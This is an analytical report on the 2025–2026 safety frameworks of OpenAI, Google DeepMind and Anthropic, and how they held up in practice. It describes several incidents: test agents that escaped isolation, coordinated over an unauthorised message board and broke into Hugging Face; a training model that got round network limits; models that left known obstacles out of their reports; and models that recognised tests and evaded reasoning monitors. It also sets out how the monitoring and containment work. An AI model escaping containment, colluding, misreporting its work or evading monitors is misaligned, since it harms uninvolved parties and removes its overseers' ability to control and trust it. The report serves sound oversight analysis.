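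The board sits above the chief executive and can reverse decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, describes the committee as "supposedly" having the power to halt a release.

Staff can report suspected violations, and OpenAI promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action". Anthropic uses the same phrase, and neither company specifies a penalty.

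### What changed from the beta

The two versions differ most in what they require before release and during training, and in what they require from outsiders. The 2023 entries come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023).

| | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Only if the risk after safeguards is medium or lower | High models need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
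| Further development | Only if the risk after safeguards is high or lower | Halt at Critical until OpenAI specifies a standard |
| Tests during training | Continual, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | At a chosen checkpoint, if forecasts suggest a severe risk before release |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and it is available |
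| Emergency drills | At least once a year | A lower priority than continuous testing of safeguards |
| Careless rivals | No provision | OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires |

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, which did not meet its new criteria.

Version 2 of the framework changed OpenAI's release policy less than Fortune (2025) suggested in reporting that the company would consider releasing "high risk" models after previously stopping at medium. The beta version rated the risk that remained after safeguards, so a very capable model could be rated medium if its safeguards were good. Under version 2, OpenAI rates the model's capability and separately assesses whether the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI had come to regard the old method, which involved repeating the capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, as flawed.

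*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new text, agrees that the structure is more sensible and welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company. Its main criticism is that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the passages on safeguards do not specify how certain OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said the revision brought stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. Version 2 does add much more detail about kinds of safeguards and ways to test them, but the appendix presents these as illustrative, and the text never gives a level of remaining risk that would be too high.

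Version 2 lowered the critical threshold in cybersecurity and raised it in biology. Under the 2023 beta, one way for a model to become critical in cybersecurity was to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", which is an almost impossible standard. Version 2 requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems", so the strictest rules apply sooner. In biology, the beta treated a model as critical if it enabled anyone to make a known weapon, and version 2 omits that condition.

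### The clause on careless rivals

Version 2 allows for the possibility that another developer will build or release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in the same area, on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
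- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune summarised this as a willingness to consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The summary leaves out the conditions and the fact that a rival's release is a trigger only if its safeguards are poor.

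The clause rests on the marginal-risk argument, and its weakness is that its conditions are easy to meet. Once a careless rival has raised the overall risk, almost any further contribution will look small in comparison. OpenAI also needs to be only slightly more protective than that rival, so the least careful company could set the standard for everyone else. The most useful condition is the duty to announce the change, because outsiders can check it.

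OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, and the framework does not require a special announcement when this happens. Anthropic's marginal-risk rule is stricter on this point because it can require a published comparison with competitors.

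### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain traces the problem to about two months earlier, when the models were still in training.

METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. So the agents were pursuing the task OpenAI had set them, but they used methods it had not permitted and harmed a company that had no part in the test.

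Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. This is a basic difficulty with if-then commitments. Safeguards that switch on when a model becomes dangerous do not help if the developer misjudges how dangerous it is, and developers run tests like this one because they do not yet know.

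It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its framework, because most of the framework's duties concern deployment. They cover public releases and "significant agents deployed only internally" if these agents substantially extend what AI can do. For a High cybersecurity model, OpenAI must have protection against misalignment in place for "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase that Version 2 does not define. A test with more than a thousand agents was certainly large, but OpenAI could argue that a test is not a deployment.

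Security controls, however, apply while a High model is still in development. They include isolating computing jobs from one another and monitoring security logs around the clock. If the models involved were High, as OpenAI's strongest released models had been in cybersecurity since February, the company arguably fell short. But the framework doesn't specify how well these practices must work, and OpenAI itself would judge whether they were adequate.

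The method of testing added to the danger. To find out the worst a model could do, the framework calls for a version with almost no refusals and the best available tools. This is a sensible way to measure risk, but it means the most dangerous version of a model exists inside the company before release, and the fullest safeguards came later. In support of this reading, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, judging by later tests, the safeguards on the company's public products at the time would have prevented the breach.

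Version 2 had already warned that a model with strong hacking abilities, if it could also work for long periods without direction, might get past isolation and monitoring and so undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. But the framework's strongest rules are for "severe harm", and the breach came nowhere near its definition of that. A company can therefore do serious damage to an outsider during a test and still say that it kept severe risk low.

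### Astra and the August pause

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

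Eleven days later, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI had also isolated its research systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring, which had previously concentrated on the work it considered riskiest.

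The new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity for warning signs and passes anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff get an urgent alert and are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, which is a considerable amount for a company short of time and chips.

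On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. The model had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found new flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also announced that day that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The company had restarted the large training run on 28 August.

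Version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI continued Astra work that met its new security requirements. The company could argue that those requirements were the specified safeguards, and that at first it had only been unable to rule out Critical. That is a fair reading of the text, but OpenAI wrote the requirements after they were already needed, and it declared Astra safe to release 25 days after suspecting it was Critical. It had expected to update the framework before this point but had not.

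The published evidence on the safeguards is encouraging but incomplete. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework does not specify whether 91.5% is enough, which depends partly on how well the other layers of protection catch the rest. OpenAI also recreated the incentive behind the Hugging Face breach. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of those tests, and Astra never did. This result is less reassuring because Astra may have known it was being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the released model, GPT-6 Astra, as already highly aware of being evaluated.

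OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It had a business reason to extend them to more customers later. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI regards sales of AI for cyberdefence as a critical source of revenue.

### The cancelled release

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at accurately telling users what work it had done.

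These are faults in the model's behavior, while the framework's thresholds are based on a model's capabilities. Version 2 lists good alignment among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that a model with dangerous capabilities is safe, so the decision fits the framework. But the framework doesn't include the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. Outsiders know that OpenAI had a standard and enforced it at some disadvantage to itself, but they can't tell how strict it was or whether it will be the same next time.

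GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, nearly two months after the cancellation of GPT-6.1. OpenAI's report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, rates it Critical in cybersecurity and High in AI self-improvement, the first time one of the company's public models has reached High in that category. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, a fault similar to one that led to that cancellation.

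The report also found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI had made this kind of monitoring central to its response to the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI discovers that a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, Version 2 requires the case for those safeguards to hold up despite that ability. Mowshowitz thinks monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but he doubts this will last.

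### New rules for training

Version 2 appears to be the latest full text of the framework. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework, and the November report still used Version 2's categories. In the meantime, the company has set out its new practices in a series of announcements. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), which covers the company's legal duties, describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

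OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that industries such as aviation use to show that a system is safe enough. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practices.

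On 18 November, OpenAI followed with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers a model's whole life cycle. The emphasis is on containment during research, then shifts to alignment tests and close monitoring once employees start using the model. After public release, OpenAI also has to guard against misuse. At least on paper, this closes the main gap in version 2 by treating training and internal use as dangerous in themselves.

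The November statement disclosed another escape. On 20 September, about three weeks after the large training run restarted, a model in training got round network restrictions and reached the internet. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a command.

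Monitoring worked better this time. It flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with the new system, the alert came more than 30 hours before the break-in. The replay is weak evidence by itself because OpenAI built the system with that incident in mind. The September case is better evidence that the monitoring works, but it is also evidence that the containment was still inadequate.

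### Did the framework work?

In the framework's favour, OpenAI delayed a flagship model, spent heavily on monitoring and cancelled an update while it was competing closely with Anthropic and raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If OpenAI had regarded the framework as public relations, it would probably have found a way to classify Astra as High.

The framework required only some of these precautions, however. The restrictions on Astra in early August followed directly from the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, which no threshold had prevented, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra under a standard that it has not published. In both cases the company's leaders chose caution, though the written rules did not require it.

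The argument against the framework is that most of the new protections arrived after a break-in at an outside company, Hugging Face. California has sued OpenAI over the incident. Defenders would probably be right to reply that version 2 was mainly a plan for releasing models safely, and that OpenAI's release safeguards would have stopped the attack. But Hugging Face had not agreed to the test or the risk, and a plan that starts at release was too narrow once the models could do damage before they were released.

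The beta framework made a dedicated Preparedness team responsible for testing models and reporting monthly to OpenAI's leaders and board. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, the month of the disclosure. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Outside evaluators may soon be able to check more of OpenAI's claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November the company agreed to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire "deep access" to its internal models and systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of work that version 2 barely covered. The evaluators can publish their findings, but OpenAI still decides whether to continue a run.

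## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that develops the Gemini models, first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times. The latest version is *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). Google commits to testing its models for dangerous abilities and to getting internal approval before releasing a model that has them. Its security commitments are less firm, and it does not explicitly promise to halt development.

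### Capability levels and early warnings

The framework centres on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. In version 3.1, Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is "significant but not severe".

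| Risk | Type of level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | TCL | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None given |
| The same weapons | CCL | Help the same people enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | CCL | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
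| Harmful manipulation | CCL (exploratory) | Substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Level 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness | TCL | Understand its setting and evade basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control | None given |
| Acceleration of AI research | CCL | Make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 |
| Automation of AI research | CCL | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

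The security levels follow RAND's scale, except for Level 2+, which Google added. It builds on RAND's second level with defences such as background checks, simulated attacks and a 24-hour response team, to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of concrete measures, which RAND offered only as information. Outsiders therefore have no checklist for deciding whether Google has reached a given level.

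Google uses "early warning evaluations" to measure how close a model is to each critical capability level (CCL). Staff give the model tools and extra computing power to draw out its abilities. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, which is meant to catch a model that could reach the CCL before the next full assessment.

### From a research speed-up to a decision

A model reaches the acceleration level for AI research when it "has been used to accelerate AI development", with the result that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". If Google had a model that might qualify, the process would run as follows:

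1. Staff test the model's research abilities. They can also look at how much Google's own research has sped up, because Google does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does.
2. If the model crosses the alert threshold, they assess how close it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan. This usually means adding safeguards. If the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, they may move the alert threshold instead.
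3. They limit what the model can access, monitor and audit its work, and train it to follow its developers' intentions. They then test whether users or the model itself could get round these measures.
4. Once the model has reached the CCL, they write a safety case for why the remaining risk of severe harm is acceptable.
5. The "appropriate governance function", an internal body that Google does not name, must accept the remaining risk before Google releases the model or puts it to high-risk use internally.

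Google must also judge that its security is adequate, and it can revise the safety case later if monitoring turns up new problems.

A newly trained model has not yet "been used", so it cannot reach this level until it has already sped up research. Google has to rely on the alert threshold for early warning, whereas Anthropic could count models it only expected to build. Google also gives no figure for "substantially", unlike OpenAI in its highest research threshold. The automation level avoids this timing problem because it depends on what a model can do, which staff can test in advance.

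The only fixed deadline for fully assessing a new frontier model is its first release outside Google, and Google can make an exception for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. Google says it also manages risk "as appropriate" throughout development. But a model could do months of research inside the company before the deadline, and the approval rule for internal use only helps if someone has checked whether the model has reached one of the framework's capability levels.

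### Misalignment and internal use in four versions

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* set levels for AI research, autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity, but had no separate category for misalignment. Version 2.0, in February 2025, added deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) records that Google planned to detect and monitor for it. Google DeepMind (2025) also introduced recommended security levels in that version.

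Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (September 2025) still described its misalignment section as "illustrative only". The section defined two levels: a model at the first could evade basic oversight, and a model at the second might undermine human control even while people monitored its outputs. It set no conditions for accepting the risk at either level.

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained that models able to speed up AI research would probably become part of the process of building and deploying AI, where they might act without direction. Google therefore extended its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of such models.

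Version 3.1 merged misalignment and AI research into one category. The first misalignment level became the stealth TCL, with almost the same wording but new requirements. Google must periodically assess the risk from any model that reaches this level, and the internal body must accept that risk before Google releases the model externally or puts it to high-risk internal use.

However, version 3.1 no longer includes the second misalignment level, and nothing in it specifically covers a model that can evade monitoring. Google also requires a safety case only for CCLs, so a model that might significantly undermine human control gets the lighter treatment meant for less-than-severe harm. Google seems to reason that misalignment becomes severe mainly when a model can also speed up AI research. That is plausible for runaway AI development, but a stealthy model with access to important systems could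 do severe damage without being a good researcher.

Google also replaced "large scale" internal deployment with "high-risk" internal deployment, meaning employees' use of a model for work that could enable a severe threat, such as automating AI research or building the company's security systems. This is an improvement, because a few agents with access to security systems can do more harm than thousands summarising meetings. The new term is also clearer than OpenAI's "large-scale internal deployment", which OpenAI does not define.

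Google still requires safeguards against the misuse of its models for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation only when it releases a model externally, because it considers background checks and access limits sufficient for its own staff. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* quotes Google's plan to give its internal teams the Argon model without cyber guardrails so that they could use its full abilities for defence.

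An exemption that relies on employees being trustworthy does not address models that cause harm without being asked to. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2026 that Gemini models had escaped a testing environment and hacked three companies, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. Google defines internal deployment as releasing a model to employees and does not mention tests, a similar gap to the one the Hugging Face breach exposed at OpenAI.

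### Security that depends on competitors

Google warns that some protections will reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It applies this to all its recommended security levels and stresses it most for Level 4, which it says the whole field must adopt. If Google guards its weights perfectly but thieves steal an equally capable model from a rival, they still get what they wanted, and Google's security has slowed its research without stopping them.

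This reasoning is weaker when Google's model is ahead of the others, because thieves cannot steal an equivalent elsewhere. It is weaker still when the danger comes from the model itself. Google notes that good security also helps prevent a model from copying its own weights out of the company, and a rival's poor security makes little difference to that risk. A company could accept the argument about theft and still have good reason to adopt Level 4 even if its rivals do not, once its models can automate AI research.

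Google has not bound itself to meet the recommended security levels. A model that reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL) can go ahead if its security meets the recommended level or if Google judges the security adequate for another reason, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Google can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. If every leading developer stayed at Level 2, Google could use that to justify staying there too.

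What remains for Google to do regardless of its rivals is mostly procedural:

- assess each new frontier model before its first general release
- write a safety case for any model that reaches a CCL, and have the internal body approve the remaining risk
- make its own judgment that security is adequate
- review the framework at least once a year

Google also "aims" to share information with governments if a model at a Critical Capability Level (CCL) poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The yearly review is a slightly weaker commitment than the yearly update Google promised in version 3.0.

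When Google assesses the risk of misuse as part of the approval, it may also consider that a similar public model has weaker safeguards. Google has no duty to disclose that it has done so, unlike OpenAI under its clause on careless rivals or Anthropic under its marginal-risk rule.

### The unnamed decision-makers

In the one-paragraph governance section of version 3.1, Google says it has clearly defined responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", with legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating problems. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the GovAI team, calls the section thin. Google does not explain who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when teams disagree. At Anthropic and OpenAI, outsiders at least know that the chief executive is responsible.

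More broadly, the commentator objects that the framework relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Google may involve outside experts "as needed", but does not specify when, in what role or with what information. The thresholds also leave a lot to judgment. The weapons TCL and CCL differ mainly in the words "significant" and "severe", and Google does not explain how to distinguish the two. The commentator also finds it unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth TCL.

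The same commentary calls version 3.1 a meaningful improvement overall, mainly because of the TCLs and the higher security standard. It also tentatively welcomes Google's decision not to follow Anthropic and OpenAI in publishing a separate document for its legal duties. A single document makes it easier to see what Google has promised, but it also means that vague wording in it does more harm.

Google defends this latitude by arguing that the science of assessing AI risk is immature, so some subjective judgment is unavoidable. It also says it cannot always know in advance which safeguards will suit models more capable than today's, and it wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

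These are good reasons not to fix every test and safeguard years ahead. But Google could still name the body that approves a safety case, and commit to telling the public when that body has approved one, without knowing anything more about future models.

### What Google disclosed about Gemini 4

Google has disclosed much more than the framework requires. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, runs to 217 pages. In the executive summary, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google said it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the CCLs for cyberattacks and biological weapons and the TCL for stealth. Google had some warning about cyberattacks, since an earlier model had crossed the alert threshold without reaching the CCL (ConductAtlas, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*).

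Under the framework, crossing an alert threshold calls for a response plan, while reaching a CCL calls for a safety case and approval. The summary's word "approaching" could describe either. Google added safeguards and gave Argon to trusted cyber defenders before the wider public. But Mowshowitz found the report's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing" and often could not tell what its scores meant.

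Google reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. Its assessments of weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation include a heading for independent outside testing, but its assessment of AI research has no such heading and relies largely on evidence from Google's own operations.

Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, about two weeks after Argon's launch. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, saying that researchers and models were "working hand in hand to advance capabilities faster". His statement is consistent with the October finding if AI speeds up some tasks while slower tasks still limit the overall pace. But the acceleration level doesn't include a number, so outsiders cannot tell how much faster Google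 would have to go to reach it.

The evidence on stealth is more worrying. Mowshowitz reports that Argon is much better than earlier models at recognising tests. It can also often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a reason to, although this hurts its performance on hard tasks. Google considers such monitoring one of its most effective techniques, and avoids training against the monitors because that could teach models to hide their reasoning. Argon's stealth ability is a step towards the second misalignment level in version 3.0, but falls short of it. That level required enough stealth to threaten human control despite monitoring, and Google removed it six months before publishing these results.

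Google said it had expanded its reporting because AI was advancing quickly and the public deserved more transparency, but Version 3.1 does not require it to publish a model report. Mowshowitz also notes that Google, like its rivals, increasingly runs many tests and then makes an overall judgment. He thinks the three major companies' practical decisions have been reasonable so far, but that this method "utterly fails" at a company that only wants to look safe.

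Carbon shows how much can depend on that judgment. *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported on 29 October that Google was initially limiting the model to a group of cyber defenders. Google made it generally available 12 days later, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Google reported that alerts about serious misbehaviour during its own coding work had fallen by almost 80%. Carbon was also better than its predecessors at finding security flaws and working out whether attackers could exploit them.

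Version 3.0 required a new risk assessment for a later version of a model if its performance had improved materially. Version 3.1 requires one only if Google also believes that the gain could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. This rule would apply to Carbon if Google treats it as a version of Argon. The change saves staff from repeating long tests after minor upgrades, and they can run lighter tests to help decide whether a full assessment is needed. But it also lets Google skip the full assessment of a stronger model because it believes the risk is still acceptable, when that assessment might have shown otherwise.

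## How frameworks treat slow and diffuse harms to society

The frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all set thresholds for biological weapons and runaway AI research, and OpenAI and Google also set them for cyberattacks. None sets a threshold for mass job loss, or for people gradually losing influence over the institutions that govern them. Google's framework is the only one under which a slow social harm, manipulation, could delay a release. These omissions are partly deliberate, and OpenAI has published its criteria for what it left out.

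### OpenAI's five criteria

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. OpenAI has not published an assessment of job loss or lost human influence against these criteria, but they are worded clearly enough to apply. The table compares these two slow harms with a weapon that could start a pandemic.

| Criterion | Pandemic weapon | Mass job loss | Gradual loss of human influence |
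|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path to severe harm | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Yes, with substitute tests | Doubtful | No |
| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes | Yes, if lost wages count as damage | Not by this definition |
| Net new: impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Yes | Yes, if it is broad enough | Yes |
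| Instantaneous or irremediable: felt at once, or inevitable because no remedy is feasible | Yes | No | Perhaps, at a late stage |

Job loss fails the criteria mainly because it is neither instantaneous nor irremediable. Layoffs spread over years, and governments can respond with benefits, retraining or taxes. Job loss is also hard to measure in advance. A test can show that a model does an accountant's tasks well, but whether accountants lose their jobs depends on prices, regulation and how much more accounting people buy when it gets cheaper. The damage itself is also debatable, because the wages workers lose may become someone else's profit.

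The measurability and severity criteria exclude the loss of human influence. Testing a model can't measure how much a parliament still depends on its voters, and an institution can stop responding to people without causing deaths or financial losses. It is less clear whether the last criterion excludes this harm, because the loss of influence might well end up permanent. But the harm doesn't qualify while remedies still exist, and once they are gone, it is too late for tracking to help.

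The last criterion, which OpenAI developed partly from Meta's framework, has a good reason behind it. If people can repair a harm after they notice it, withholding a useful model may be worse than releasing it, monitoring its effects and responding to problems. A framework that listed every social problem would also distract staff from the few that could kill thousands of people. But the first argument depends on someone else repairing the harm, and OpenAI does not have to check that anyone can or will.

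OpenAI has also been flexible about indirect risks. It tracks AI self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in AI could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", even though the acceleration would not directly injure anyone. Its second list, Research Categories, covers risks that don't yet meet the criteria, such as models deliberately underperforming in safety tests. OpenAI promises to develop better threat models and tests for these risks. It did not list job loss or the loss of human influence, although doing so would not have committed it to delaying anything.

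### Persuasion leaves one framework and enters another

About two months before publishing the beta version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) listed persuasion among the risks it planned to track. Under the beta, a model reached the Critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. In April 2025, version 2 removed persuasion from the tracked risks and did not make it a Research Category.

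OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would rely on its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of influence operations. It also supported bills in Florida and California on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

OpenAI did not specify which criterion persuasion failed to meet. It was most likely the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, since people can rebut a lie and voters can remove a government. But persuasion may make these remedies less effective, because the voters and officials who would have to act may themselves have been persuaded.

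Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, found that experts disagreed about how the update treated persuasion. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI defended it, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly defined than a weapons attack. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more broadly that companies might drop risks from their frameworks just as their models came close to posing them.

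Google moved in the opposite direction five months later, when Flynn and colleagues announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. They said it applied Google's earlier research on how AI manipulates people. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quoted a Google DeepMind representative who mentioned a new set of tests. By November, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed manipulation among four areas where severe risk was most likely to arise from future models.

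Before Google can release a model that reaches this level to the public, the model needs a safety case and internal approval. But Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls the level exploratory, and it cites the slower pace of harm and society's ability to defend itself as reasons against expensive security for such models. This reasoning has had little effect in practice, because Google recommends the same security for them as for models that could help with weapons. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion altogether for similar reasons.

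OpenAI again listed manipulation as a risk in May 2026, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties. The framework includes election interference and influence operations among its systemic risks, as the EU's code of practice does. OpenAI sets three tiers of ability for each of the other risk categories, but none for manipulation. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but it has not defined that level for manipulation.

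OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing a model beforehand. This claim is reasonable for propaganda campaigns, because investigators can look for groups of accounts working together. Monitoring would work less well if a model nudged opinions in one direction across millions of ordinary conversations in which no user broke a rule.

### How Google measures manipulation

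Google's research shows that a developer can measure at least part of this risk before release. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. The paper defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts, and distinguishes it from rational persuasion, which offers evidence that the person can examine and reject.

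Each study followed the same steps:

1. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group read information cards. The other two chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal, for at least five exchanges. For one of the chat groups, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. For the other, they gave no such instruction and told it not to deceive anyone.
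3. Participants rated their belief again. They then decided whether to commit to a related action, first in principle and then with money.
4. The researchers explained the study and checked that participants had understood the explanation.

The researchers measured the model's propensity to manipulate by counting the manipulative tactics in the conversations. They measured its efficacy by comparing changes in belief and behaviour after the conversations with those in the group that read the cards. The cards were also one-sided, so the study compared biased conversation with biased reading.

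The model could manipulate people when told to, and it changed both their beliefs and their behaviour. Results varied by country and subject, and *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the model was least effective on health. It used manipulative tactics most when instructed to, but using more of them did not consistently make it more successful. Developers therefore can't assume that training a model to use fewer manipulative tactics makes it worse at changing people's minds.

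The efficacy measure also includes honest persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI changed voters' minds mainly by presenting relevant facts, and in which it persuaded people better than paid human persuaders. A model might therefore swing an election without doing anything that Google would call manipulation. That would give great influence to whoever chose the facts, though some people would see it as healthy argument.

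These studies fall far short of showing harm on the "severe scale" that Google's threshold requires. The researchers could not ethically cause serious harm, so they studied mild effects, and King cautions that behaviour in the lab does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. Mild effects can still add up. A chatbot that changed the vote of one user in 200 would move 50,000 votes if ten million voters used it. Opposing campaigns with their own chatbots might cancel this out, or one side might have a much better model. Google has not published a figure for the size of effect in a study that would put a model at the threshold.

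### Anthropic and the global balance of power

Anthropic comes closest to naming concentrated power as a danger. Its threshold for automated research covers fields in which fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, because current models are strong at it and their abilities in it are easier to assess. Faster AI research could also bring on the other dangers sooner.

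A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic sees or expects two years of AI progress at the previous rate within one year, probably because of automation, with signs of further acceleration.

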